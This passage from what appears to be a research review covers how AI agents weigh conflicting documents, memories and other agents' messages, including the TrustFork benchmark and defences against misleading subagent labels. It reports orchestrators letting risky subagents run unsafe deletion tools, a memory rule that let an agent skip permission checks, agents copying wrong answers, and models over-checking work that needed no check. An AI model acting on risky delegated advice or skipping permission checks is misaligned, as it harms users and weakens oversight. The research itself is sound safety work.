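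Counting how many articles supported each figure would have helped with the penalty question. If all five articles came from independent sources that were each right 70% of the time, a four-to-one split would give odds of (0.7 ÷ 0.3)³, or about 13 to 1, in favor of $2.5 million. An agent that started with no preference between the two figures should be 93% sure that $2.5 million, the true figure, was correct.

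The agents did not search much more when the false article was present. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 tool calls per question with it and 6.45 without. The agents failed in two different ways. In one run, GPT-4o searched once, read only the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In other runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still answered $8.7 million. More searching might not have fixed this second failure. On another question, GPT-5 made 162 tool calls and still put events in the wrong order.

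People did far better with the same search tools. On 50 questions from one of the artificial internets, they were right 98% of the time without the false article and 93% with it. Shah and Ozgur use this result only to show that the questions were answerable. Each question appeared in both conditions, so some participants may have remembered an answer they had already found.

Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents treat a high rank as a sign of reliability, but they never moved the false article to a lower position. Its text may account for much of the effect, since it gave precise details and dismissed the right answer in advance. Testing the same article in fifth place would help separate the two explanations. All six models are also old now, and newer agents may search more carefully.

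### Searching for confirmation

An agent that has accepted the $8.7 million figure might next search for "$8.7 million penalty", which would probably bring up the false article again. A search for the text of the law could show that the figure is wrong.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026), a study of agents that delegate work to other agents, claims that agents tend to seek evidence confirming a source they trust. It cites an experiment in *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026). But that experiment tests whether models look for evidence against their own guesses, and it includes no source for them to trust or distrust.

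Jhaveri and colleagues adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason gave to people in 1960. The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, guesses the rule, proposes three more numbers and learns whether they fit. It can repeat this for up to 45 turns. In Wason's original puzzle, the numbers were 2, 4, 6 and the rule was any increasing sequence. Someone who guesses "even numbers rising by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 will get a yes and learn little. Trying 1, 2, 3 will also get a yes, which shows that the guess is wrong.

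All eleven model configurations proposed more tests that fitted their current guess than tests that did not. Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that had helped people. The first was to make each new test the opposite of the last in some respect. The second was to find two rules, one for the numbers that fit and one for those that don't. The table shows the average share of puzzles solved.

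| Models | No extra instruction | Try opposites | Find two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with long reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without it | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Both instructions helped the models that reasoned at length, but asking for two rules made the other models worse on average. Failures also had causes other than confirming tests. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 41%, even though a smaller share of its proposed tests went against its guess. A confirming test can also be useful when the true rule is narrower than the guess, because the answer may be no.

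The puzzle gives some reason to expect one-sided searches, but it doesn't show that trust in a source causes them. A direct test would give agents the same first page under a trusted or an untrusted name and compare their next queries. Brown and colleagues suggest that something similar happens when a model judges another agent's work. When the evidence is spread across files and websites, a misleading expert note may influence which checks the judge runs and when it stops, whereas a conclusive test suite gives the judge a clear result to weigh against the note. This is their interpretation of differences between their sets of tasks, and they did not measure the effect separately.

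### How answers represent conflicting documents

An agent that has found both sides of a dispute still has to decide how to report it. Many automatic checks accept a claim if at least one document supports it, even if another contradicts it. Liu and colleagues instead break an answer into separate claims and compare each one with every document. They then calculate two scores:

CS-C = claims that some documents support and others contradict ÷ all claims

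CS-R = average, over all claims, of contradicting documents ÷ (supporting + contradicting documents)

Lower ratios are better. Suppose two documents recommend a vaccine for everyone and two describe exceptions for people with severe allergies. The claim that everyone should get the vaccine conflicts with two of the four documents, so its ratio is 0.5. A claim that recommends the vaccine but mentions the exceptions has a ratio of 0, because Liu and colleagues count partial support as support.

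Three models each wrote 100 short reports from documents that disagreed. One prompt did not mention disagreement, one included an instruction to hedge, and one gave detailed rules for attributing claims and noting conflicts. The table shows CS-C.

| Model | Plain prompt | Hedge | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

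About half of the claims conflicted with at least one document, whichever prompt was used. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's CS-R was only 0.15. Its two scores together imply that when a claim was conflicted, on average at most about 28% of the relevant documents contradicted it. The reports seem mostly to have followed the majority of the relevant documents.

These scores probably exaggerate the problem. If a report states that one study found a benefit and another found none, the method may split the sentence into two claims and count both as conflicted, even though the report is balanced. The method also gives every document equal weight, so a report that rightly ignores a conspiracy website can score worse for doing so.

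Telling a model about a conflict can still improve its answer. Liu and colleagues had four models answer two-option questions about common misconceptions using ten retrieved documents. Each model then checked its answer for conflicts and answered again with the result of the check. The next table covers only questions where the check found a conflict, with d' calculated from the two rates.

| Model | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | d' |
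|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 74% | 2.9% | 2.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64% | 3.8% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 49% | 1.6% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 37% | 3.9% | 1.4 |

Unlike most of the warnings about users and reviewers, this feedback produced many useful flips and few harmful ones. Part of the gain may have come from the second attempt alone, since Liu and colleagues did not test asking the model to answer again without the feedback. The right option may also often be the more cautious one. For example, the right answer to "What is the biggest university in the country?" is that it depends on the country. If so, a model would score better just by becoming more cautious.

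The feedback did not teach the models which documents to trust. One model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer after several authoritative-looking documents described chewing as illegal. Asking GPT-OSS-20B to rate the documents' trustworthiness before answering raised its overall accuracy only from 85.0% to 85.2%.

### Conflicts among stored memories

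Many agents also keep records of past conversations, and these can disagree with one another. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, wrote 541 conflicts into the memories of 40 invented users and made sure that the records could not settle any of them. The conflicts are of three kinds:

- Context: the best way to reach someone about work depends on the work setting, which the question leaves out.
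- Changing behaviour: a user repeatedly adopts and abandons a sleep schedule, so the latest record may not last.
- Sources: a written policy requires separate insurance claims, but an unconfirmed verbal exception allows the user to file them together.

Two other models scored the responses out of 20 for recognising the conflict, explaining it, matching confidence to the evidence, asking for missing information and staying faithful to the records. Even when given all the relevant records, the best of five models averaged less than 15. Average scores were about 15 for conflicts of context, about 12 for conflicts of sources and 10 to 11 for conflicts involving changing behaviour. The models described conflicts better than they acted on them. On changing behaviour, they scored about 3.5 out of 4 for faithfulness to the records but only about 0.7 for asking a useful question. For example, a model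 might accurately recount several failed sleep schedules and then recommend another fixed schedule.

An agent can't recognise a conflict if its memory has already lost one side of it. Yang and colleagues presented the same information as dialogue to four memory systems, which condense conversations into short records. Letta preserved the complete conflict in 92% of cases, Mem0 in 69%, A-mem in 47% and MemOS in 46%. If a system keeps a verbal exception but drops the written policy it contradicts, the agent sees only one claim and has no sign that anything is missing. Adding six irrelevant records on related topics caused a smaller problem, lowering the average score by less than one point.

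Simple rules for choosing a record also fail on these conflicts. Taking the latest record treats a temporary phase as permanent, and a fixed ranking of sources doesn't account for what information each source could have. Majority voting tied in 28% of the context conflicts, and even a clear majority would not show which context applies now.

Yang and colleagues therefore had models choose an action before writing a reply. The model could commit to an answer, give conditional advice, ask a question, verify a claim, defer the decision or suggest a trial the user could reverse. This made Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4o better at matching their advice to the evidence, but Gemini's responses covered less of the relevant information, so its overall score hardly changed.

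None of the 541 conflicts had a settled answer, so the test can't detect an agent that hedges when it should commit to an answer. If the example above included a signed amendment allowing the user to file the insurance claims together, the conflict would be settled, and a good agent should stop asking and help the user file them.

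## When another agent reports a result or asks to be trusted with a task

A conflicting claim may also come from another agent. In the simplest arrangement, called a handoff, one agent drafts an answer and a second checks it and writes the final version. In larger systems, an orchestrator divides a job among subagents and collects their results. Like the second agent in a handoff, it has to decide what to believe, but it also decides which subagents to consult and which may change files or run commands.

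Two studies of these arrangements from September 2026 seem to conflict on how much labels matter. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a wrong message misled the receiving agent about as often whether the prompt attributed it to a teammate, an unverified tool or nobody. Mao and colleagues found that changing subagents' names and descriptions was associated with large changes in which subagents received work and whose advice prevailed.

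### A draft passed to a second agent

Gong and colleagues had a sender agent answer a question and pass its reasoning and answer to a receiver agent. The receiver also had its own evidence, such as the passages that contain the answer or the structure of a database. The researchers kept this evidence fixed and changed only the message. They left it as the sender wrote it, replaced it with a neutral placeholder, or reversed its conclusion. In further runs, they removed the receiver's evidence.

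The tasks came from five benchmarks covering database queries (BIRD), questions that combine facts from several passages (HotpotQA, LBMusique and 2WikiMultihopQA) and reading comprehension (DROP). GPT-4o mini was usually the sender. The five receivers were GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6 Plus.

A receiver with no evidence gained a lot from the message. On HotpotQA, it raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33% to 67%. When the same model had the evidence, the message lowered its score from 73% to 67%.

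To find the cases where the message did harm, the researchers looked at questions that a receiver could solve on its own, meaning it answered correctly from the evidence in at least two of three runs. There were 2,667 of these across the 25 combinations of receiver and benchmark. With the message present, receivers got 297 of them (11.1%) wrong. The highest rate was 32%, for Kimi K2.6 on database queries.

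The 11.1% understates the effect of a wrong message, because the sender was right on many of the 2,667 questions. In a HotpotQA test that used only wrong messages, GPT-4o mini gave up 17 of 64 right answers (27%). It gave up only one when the message was hidden, so variation between runs explains little of the effect.

Receivers usually copied the sender's mistake. In 77 of the 82 harmful changes the researchers checked (94%), the new answer matched the sender's wrong answer. If the message had merely confused the receivers, their errors would have varied more.

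### Why an extra message should do no harm

Decision theory's free-disposal principle provides a standard for judging these losses. An agent that can ignore a message without penalty should do at least as well on average with the message as without it. A receiver that scores 73% from its own evidence can keep scoring 73% by disregarding every message, so it should act on a message only when doing so improves its chances.

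The principle applies to averages. Even an ideal receiver would sometimes give up a right answer because a usually reliable sender disagreed, so the 297 lost answers alone do not violate the principle. The proper test is whether the message lowers average accuracy when the receiver has evidence. Gong and colleagues report this comparison for 20 combinations, excluding DROP. The message significantly lowered accuracy in 13 and raised it in four. Six of the 13 losses remain significant after a strict correction for running 20 tests.

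The average effect over all 25 combinations was close to zero, at −0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4.1 to 3.3), but it combines large gains and losses. The message raised GPT-4o mini's score on 2WikiMultihopQA by 21.8 points and lowered GLM-5's score on database queries by 12.7. The quality of the sender matters too. When GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 or Qwen Plus wrote the messages, the average effect was positive on both benchmarks where the researchers tried them, by 1 to 29 points.

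The receiver may have done worse with the message even though it was able to ignore it. The principle guarantees a benefit only to an agent with accurate beliefs about the sender, and the prompt included no record of the sender's past accuracy. A receiver that assumed the sender was usually right would have been mistaken on database queries, where GPT-4o mini got 61% wrong, though the prompt for those queries warned that the draft might be wrong.

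Developers often assume that a handoff adds a cross-check and can't do harm. They expect the second agent to benefit when the first is right and to fall back on its own evidence when the first is wrong. If the second agent fails to disregard wrong reports, adding it can make the system less accurate, as well as slower and more expensive.

### What the receiver follows

To create the reversed messages, another model switched the sender's conclusion from wrong to right or from right to wrong, then adjusted the reasoning to match. The table shows the receiver's scores. The last row covers only 16 questions.

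| Benchmark | Sender's original answer | No message | Original message | Reversed message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Right | 90.8% | 96.0% | 57.0% |
| HotpotQA | Wrong | 57.4% | 37.0% | 66.7% |
| LBMusique | Right | 68.2% | 90.3% | 50.9% |
| LBMusique | Wrong | 11.0% | 8.0% | 50.2% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Right | 54.0% | 82.7% | 10.6% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Wrong | 17.1% | 18.5% | 64.5% |

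The receiver had the same evidence in every column, but its score depended on the message's conclusion. The receiver could still have been responding to reasons, since the reversed messages argued for their new conclusions. Gong and colleagues therefore made a smaller edit to messages that were originally right, changing the final answer and at most one sentence that stated it, and leaving the rest of the reasoning unchanged.

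On LBMusique, GPT-4o mini then gave up 12 of 48 right answers and DeepSeek 13 of 51. On HotpotQA, they gave up 9 of 81 and 10 of 80, respectively. Kimi gave up only 5 of 132 across the two benchmarks, and the three models together gave up one of 113 correct database queries. Receivers that switched followed the message's stated conclusion even though their own evidence and most of the message's reasoning still supported the right answer.

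The researchers also checked whether reviewing an answer would cause the same damage without a message. On HotpotQA questions where the sender was wrong, they compared receivers that reviewed their answers with and without the message. Across three models, 47 answers were right only without the message, and five were right only with it.

Answering before it saw the message did not protect the receiver either. This differs from Bui's results with a private list of claims, though that list contained more than an answer.

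### The label on a message

Receivers might copy a draft because the prompt says a teammate wrote it. To test this, Gong and colleagues presented the same wrong HotpotQA messages under different descriptions. The table shows how often receivers gave up an answer they could get right alone.

| Description of the message | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek V3.2 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message hidden | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
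| From a teammate | 26.6% | 15.6% | 4.3% |
| From an unverified tool | 25.0% | 12.5% | 4.3% |
| No source given | 28.1% | 15.6% | 8.6% |
| From a teammate, with a note that the evidence takes precedence | 25.0% | 10.9% | 5.7% |

None of the differences between the visible versions was statistically significant. For GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek, the researchers could also show that most of the differences were smaller than five percentage points. But five points is about a third of DeepSeek's rate, and each figure is based on only 64 to 70 questions. The results show that most of the copying did not depend on the word "teammate", but they don't rule out that labels have some effect.

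These labels were also fairly weak. Unlike the cues that strongly affected short trivia claims, they didn't present the message as expert-written or verified. A label may add less to a draft with several sentences of reasoning than to a bare claim.

In 60 cases where DeepSeek or Kimi adopted the sender's error, the receiver almost always cited relevant evidence in its written reasoning. One question was which of two directors, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter, is from the United States. DeepSeek wrote that Richter was born in Connecticut and that its teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", then chose Wang too, "for consistency".

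Asking for step-by-step reasoning was an unreliable defence against another agent's errors. When the researchers planted errors in HotpotQA messages, it reduced DeepSeek's adoption rate from 45% to 9%. It did not reliably reduce the adoption of mistakes the sender had made itself, and GPT-5.4's adoption rate for those mistakes rose from 15% to 32%. A test that used only planted errors would have made step-by-step reasoning look much more effective.

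### The cost of deleting messages

One way to limit the harm from wrong messages is to delete them. When Gong and colleagues removed only messages they knew to be wrong, the receiver's score rose by 10.9 points on database queries and 1.7 points on 2WikiMultihopQA. Removing correct messages lowered it by 20.7 and 25.4 points. In real use, nobody knows in advance which messages are wrong, so a detector has to flag them. By the same break-even rule as for critics, deleting flagged messages raises the database score only if more than 66% of them are wrong (20.7 ÷ (10.9 + 20.7)). The threshold for 2WikiMultihopQA is 94%, because wrong messages did little harm there and correct ones helped a lot.

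The researchers then used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a detector. On database queries, 92% of the messages it flagged were wrong, and deleting all the flagged messages raised accuracy from 40.0% to 46.0%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, only 35% of the flagged messages were wrong, and deleting them lowered the score from 74.2% to 73.0%. The database gain is less impressive than it looks, because simply rerunning the same receiver on the flagged queries raised accuracy to 44.7%. Deleting the message and giving the query to a different model raised it to 49.3%.

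A specific warning can work without deletion. Telling the receiver how the draft conflicted with the evidence helped more than a general warning that it might contain errors. A warning about an invented conflict did not help, so the receivers were responding to the details and not just becoming more cautious. The researchers knew the right answers when they wrote the accurate warnings, but a deployed system would not.

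Deleting messages that end with a wrong answer also discards any useful work in them. Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong but Useful*, gave an integrating model five messages from other agents and measured how its success changed when they removed one. In one engineering problem about rolling metal, all five messages gave wrong answers. One of them contained a formula that gives the correct answer, 7.00 mm, but its final answer was 1.73 mm. The integrating model was right in 13 of 40 attempts with all five messages and in none of 20 without the message containing the formula. When they removed a different message instead, it was right in 19 of 20.

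To check whether such benefits were real, Yang and colleagues used new calls to retest 73 wrong messages that had seemed to help a Gemma model. They confirmed the benefit for 34, compared with at most 11 to 21 expected by chance, depending on the estimate. The result was weaker for a second model, gpt-oss, and no longer met their strictest criterion when they left out one of the five benchmarks. They also found no practical way to tell in advance which wrong messages would help.

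Gong and colleagues also found that when Kimi K2.6 was the sender on LBMusique, its wrong messages lowered the receiver's score by 22.8 points on questions the receiver could solve alone and raised it by 19.1 points on the others. In most cases where a wrong message helped, the right answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning. A receiver should therefore check the sender's reasoning and treat the conclusion as only one possible result of it.

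### Choosing who may act

An orchestrator has to assign work before it has seen any results, and it may have only a model's name or description to judge by. Using that information is normal practice. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of orchestrators, rewards them for considering each model's description before assigning a subtask and for comparing the results instead of trusting one helper blindly.

Mao and colleagues study what happens when a subagent's description is misleading or the subagent itself is unsafe. Their benchmark, TrustFork, gives an orchestrator a user's request and four subagents. One subagent has a risky goal, such as finishing the job without regard to danger, and the other three serve the user. The orchestrator cannot inspect or change the workspace directly, so every change goes through a subagent it has authorised.

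The researchers call this delegated power operational authority and follow it through four stages:

- Scope: which subagent receives the work.
- Verification: which subagent checks it.
- Adoption: whose recommendation the orchestrator accepts.
- Execution: which subagent makes the change.

In one run, a user asked for more disk space, and the installed cleaning tool was unsafe. The orchestrator let a subagent run the tool; the subagent was labelled as a member of the orchestrator's model family. Another subagent checked the work only after the deletion, and the task ended as a success.

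TrustFork has 1,890 tasks based on 30 such scenarios. The researchers ran them on 16 combinations of eight orchestrating models and three harnesses, the programs that run agents and carry messages between them. Each task either hides the subagents' identities or shows one kind of label: the model's name, its tier (frontier or efficient), or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's family. Each kind of label has a true version and a false one.

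False family labels increased how often the orchestrator obtained the risky response, from 25.9% of tasks to 74.6%. They also increased how often the risky subagent received work, from 62.3% to 77.7%, and how often its response governed execution, from 18.1% to 25.3%. The first pair of figures presumably covers a different set of tasks, since orchestrators gave the risky subagent work far more often than 25.9% of the time.

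Swapping two subagents' model names had similar effects, raising the share of tasks in which the risky subagent received work from 64.2% to 79.1%. Reversing the tiers had little overall effect on which subagents received work, but the orchestrator consulted the risky subagent first in 33.9% of tasks, up from 12.3%.

These comparisons isolate the effect of the label less well than the label test on handoffs. Seven displays, three risky goals and three consultation rules make 63 combinations, and each scenario has 63 tasks, so each combination was tested with only one mix of underlying models. Truthful and false labels could therefore have appeared with different mixes. In a published example of swapped model names, the risky subagent also moved from last to first on the list. Some of the measured effect may come from these differences rather than the label.

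### When the evidence contradicts the risky advice

When some evidence contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still adopted that response or let it govern execution in 72.0% of runs, on average across the 16 systems. This rate, the study's main measure, ranged from 48.0% for Minimax-M3 in one harness to 100% for Kimi-K2.6.

The 72% figure doesn't measure how many of those runs ended in harm. Kimi-K2.6 scored 13.6 out of 100 for harm in the final state, one of the lowest scores in the study, and a run that simply avoids the danger scores 20. The figure also doesn't measure how often contradiction occurs. In a separate count, Mao and colleagues found authority persisting after contradiction in 760 of 27,826 valid runs. That count may use a narrower definition, but it suggests this was fairly rare overall.

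Consulting more subagents helped only partly. Orchestrators adopted unsafe advice in 63.8% of tasks with at least one unsafe response when they could choose how many subagents to consult, and in 33.5% when they had to consult all four. However, the share of tasks in which the risk reached the final state fell by only about five percentage points. The extra responses contained more evidence against the risky advice, but also more evidence for it.

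When orchestrators consulted all four subagents, a safer response was available in 84.0% of the tasks where one subagent recommended a dangerous action, but it determined the outcome in only 25.0%. Orchestrators adopted unsafe advice in about a third of tasks. In the remaining cases, they may have combined responses or done nothing.

Orchestrators saw no evidence against any response in 73.2% of tasks when they chose whom to consult, and in 48.8% when they consulted everyone. Without such evidence, they never reassigned the work. The harness also affected what they saw. A safer response was visible in 65.6% of tasks under OpenCode and 51.3% under Pi, but only 20.0% under OpenClaw, even when the harness had launched every subagent the orchestrator requested.

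When evidence did arrive, the risk reached the final state in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator corrected course before the first action, and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards. Subagents almost never undid a completed dangerous action.

When the contradicting evidence came from a subagent in the orchestrator's own model family, the orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% when it came from another family. This may be because the evidence was more mixed in the same-family cases, where some of it still supported the risky response 47.4% of the time, compared with none of the time in the other cases. The orchestrator had also consulted the risky subagent first in 61.2% of the same-family tasks, compared with 23.6% of the others.

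### Hiding, proving or checking

Mao and colleagues tested three defences with Minimax-M3 as the orchestrator. Anonymisation hides all signs of which model a subagent is. Attestation shows each subagent's model identity and guarantees that it is genuine. Verification before action blocks each change to the workspace until the subagent has made a fresh read-only check of the evidence. The table shows two of the eight measures and the time per task, and lower is better for all three.

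| Harness | Defence | Missed risk (0–100) | Harm in final state (0–100) | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | None | 24.9 | 17.6 | 153 |
| OpenCode | Anonymisation | 16.0 | 18.1 | 270 |
| OpenCode | Attestation | 20.6 | 24.1 | 266 |
| OpenCode | Verification | 13.4 | 17.3 | 341 |
| OpenClaw | None | 25.7 | 16.7 | 285 |
| OpenClaw | Anonymisation | 19.5 | 14.4 | 287 |
| OpenClaw | Attestation | 26.6 | 16.9 | 269 |
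| OpenClaw | Verification | 32.0 | 17.7 | 370 |
| Pi | None | 23.1 | 20.6 | 132 |
| Pi | Anonymisation | 14.0 | 22.1 | 160 |
| Pi | Attestation | 15.1 | 23.4 | 139 |
| Pi | Verification | 15.2 | 21.6 | 187 |

Anonymisation was the most consistent defence, with better results in 20 of 24 comparisons across all measures and harnesses. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) gives examples of a similar benefit in debates between agents, which looked more closely at one another's arguments when they could not see who had made them. But anonymisation lowered harm scores in only one harness, and no defence lowered them by more than 2.3 points in any harness.

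Attestation raised harm in all three harnesses, though only very slightly under OpenClaw. It proves which model is running, but a genuine frontier model can still follow a poisoned instruction or pursue a risky goal. The proof may therefore make the orchestrator more confident in a subagent that is no safer.

Hiding identities also discards information that an orchestrator could use to match models to tasks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes keeping this information but basing it on a verifiable record of past work on each kind of task. Agents with a weak record would face spending caps and mandatory oversight, while those with a strong one would work with little intervention. Such a record would be better evidence of reliability than a brand name, but it could not show that an agent's current instructions have not been tampered with.

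Verification before action reduced missed risk under OpenCode and Pi but increased it under OpenClaw. Whether this helps depends on what the subagent checks. In one run, a subagent was asked to confirm the wording of a new rule in the agent's memory and did so accurately. But no one checked whether the rule was safe, and it allowed the agent to skip permission checks.

### How far to trust the judge

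Most of the TrustFork results depend on labels from another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which read each run and judged who had authority at each stage. Human experts rescored 96 runs without seeing the model's labels. On whether risky advice had prevailed despite contradiction, the two sets of labels matched in 92.7% of runs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.72. This agreement is high enough to support a large overall effect, but small differences between systems could come from labeling errors.

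The judge saw the same labels as the orchestrator when it assessed authority, although it scored the individual responses without them. If labels bias the judge too, it may be wrong about whether a decision followed the evidence. The order of the calls and the return of each response are safer measures because ordinary code extracted them from the record.

### When a check is worth its cost

Orchestrators can also check too much. Suppose an orchestrator is 90% sure that a subagent's patch is correct, and using a bad patch would lose 10 units. The expected loss without a test is 1. A perfect test takes 0.5 units and replacing a bad patch takes 3, so testing lowers the expected loss to 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8, and the orchestrator should run the test. If a bad patch would lose only 5 units, the expected loss without a test is 0.5, so the orchestrator should skip the test. If a bad patch would lose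 only 2 units, the orchestrator would use it even after a failed test, because replacing it takes 3. The test then has no value because its result can't change the decision.

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios of this kind. Each prompt stated how the partner behaved and what every action cost. The model then made three consecutive decisions, such as whether to rely on the partner, check its work or help it. Because the rules were complete, the researchers could calculate the best choice at each step.

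GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 96.9% of scenarios. The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%, and they often bought tests they did not need. In 32 scenarios where testing was not worth the fee, Claude Sonnet 5 tested in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one of these scenarios, a test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. More than half of the unnecessary tests could not have improved any later decision.

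An agent can adjust to evidence in the right direction and still be too cautious. In one pair of scenarios, the best choice was to keep a basic contract after a partner succeeded and to switch to a performance-based one after it failed. Gemini and Sonnet bought more protection after failure than after success, but too much both times. They chose a performance-based contract after success and a guaranteed one after failure.

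Despite its near-perfect score on Chu and Huang's tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol still followed risky advice in 48.6% of the TrustFork runs under OpenCode where that advice was contradicted. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. Chu and Huang told the models how each partner's reliability worked and listed the possible actions with their costs. In TrustFork, an orchestrator had to notice the danger, work out which subagent had misjudged it and decide to check before the damage occurred. A model can be good at weighing stated probabilities and still fail to recognise when it needs to weigh them.

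### Why the findings about labels may not conflict

A label may add little to a message that an agent has already read, but it may still determine whose message the agent reads and who is allowed to act on it. In a handoff, the receiver always gets the draft, its reasoning and the evidence. An orchestrator sees the labels before it has any work to compare.

Suppose an orchestrator adopts a risky report 30% of the time when it reads one, whatever the label. If a false label raises the chance that it consults the risky subagent from 25% to 75%, the chance that it adopts the risky report triples from 7.5% to 22.5%, even though the report is no more convincing.

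Neither study tests this interpretation directly, and one TrustFork result fits it less well. In tasks where contradicting evidence had arrived, swapping the model names still raised adoption of the risky response from 58.0% to 69.9%, which could mean that labels also affect how orchestrators weigh responses. But the swap also made the risky subagent more likely to have an assigned role in these tasks (82.0%, up from 68.4%), so the earlier assignment may explain the higher adoption.

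The labels may also explain the difference, since a model's name or tier suggests how capable it is, while "teammate" gives almost no information about competence. The handoff study used factual questions and database queries, whereas TrustFork used risky changes to a workspace, and the two studies had almost no models in common.

A direct test would swap labels among the same subagents at different times. In some runs, the labels would be swapped before the orchestrator chose which subagents to consult. In others, the orchestrator would consult all the subagents without labels, then see either true or swapped labels on their finished reports. If labels mainly affect which subagents are consulted, the early swap should change the outcome much more than the late one. If the late swap has as large an effect, the orchestrator is also giving a report more weight because of the name on it.

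## When several agents disagree

An orchestrator that consults several subagents may get different answers and have to return one. It can take a majority vote or pass all the answers to one deciding agent. It can also let the agents read one another's answers and revise their own before they vote, which researchers call multi-agent debate. With any of these methods, an answer that more agents support is more likely to be chosen, so the quality of the result depends on how reliably agreement among the agents indicates a correct answer.

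### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Suppose five agents each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single agent.

Copies of one model are close to the second case. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions to five copies of GPT-4o. A single copy was right 75.1% of the time and a majority vote 76.2%. If the copies' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 90% of the time. All five copies agreed on 3,852 questions, and the published figures imply that they were right on roughly 86% of those. Five independent agents of the same accuracy would be right more than 99% of the time when they all agreed. The copies had the same training, so when one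 gets a question wrong, the others usually do too.

Agents also lose independence when they read one another's answers. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), seven models gave verdicts, saw the other six verdicts and could then change their own. Of the 270 changes made when the other six had a clear majority, 260 moved towards it. Some of this may be sensible, since a majority is a form of evidence, but it makes the final count misleading. If seven independent judges, each right 70% of the time, split four to three, an observer with no initial preference should be 70% sure of the majority's verdict. If the three dissenters then give way, an observer who treats the seven matching votes as independent would be 99.7% sure, even though the judges have no new evidence. A system can keep the information in the first split by recording the votes before the discussion.

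### One deciding agent and five peers

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, tested a single agent that makes the decision after reading an answer and a one-sentence reason from each of five peers. The researchers secretly told between zero and five peers to argue for the same wrong option, while the others tried to answer correctly. The deciding agent saw the question and all five responses in random order. In the main experiment, it ran on the same model as its peers.

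The table shows how often the deciding agent was right on questions about gender from BBQ, a test of social bias. In these questions, the passage doesn't contain enough information to answer, so the right answer is "unknown". A wrong peer names one of the people in the passage.

| Deciding agent | No wrong peers | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 91% | 78% | 61% | 30% |
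| Qwen2.5 14B | 99% | 99% | 94% | 57% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 95% | 81% | 35% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95% | 89% | 61% | 17% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 96% | 83% | 38% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98% | 93% | 68% | 49% | 42% |

Most of the models held up against two wrong peers and started to fail once the wrong peers were in the majority. For five of the six, the fourth wrong peer reduced accuracy more than the third. Clear evidence helped somewhat. When the passage contained the answer, GPT-4o was still right 39% of the time against five wrong peers. On science and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, its accuracy fell from 54% with no wrong peers to 41% with three and 20% with five.

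Ko and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, o4-mini, as the deciding agent, with GPT-4o as its peers. On questions about race that gave too little information to answer, o4-mini was right 99% of the time with no wrong peers, 67% with three and 28% with five. All of these models, including o4-mini, are old by now, but the result suggests that reasoning alone does not stop wrong peers from swaying a model.

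The instructions probably caused part of the fall. The prompt told the deciding agent to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents" and not to explain its reasons, and the system prompt told it to combine their views into one conclusion. An agent that followed five unanimous peers was therefore partly following instructions, though it could still have checked the passage it was given. Repeating the test with instructions to answer from the passage and treat the peers' responses only as advice would show how much of the fall remains.

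### More capable, longer and more persuasive peers

Wrong peers did more harm when they ran on a stronger model. When Qwen2.5 14B faced three wrong peers, its accuracy on BBQ was 79% if the peers ran on the smaller Qwen2.5 7B and 69% if they ran on the 14B model. The gap was much larger on questions about whether a task needs an external tool, where accuracy was 39% and 9%. Ko and colleagues call this the effect of perceived expertise, but the deciding agent saw its peers identified by number, not by model. The stronger peers must have had more influence because of what they wrote, perhaps because they gave more plausible reasons for the false answer.

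Longer arguments also did more harm. When Ko and colleagues lengthened a single wrong peer's explanation from one sentence to three paragraphs, Qwen2.5 7B lost three to four percentage points on BBQ. Qwen2.5 14B lost about ten points when the passage contained the answer, but almost nothing when the passage was uninformative. Ko and colleagues attribute this to length, though a three-paragraph explanation can also give more reasons. Padding a short argument without adding reasons would separate the effect of length from that of extra reasons.

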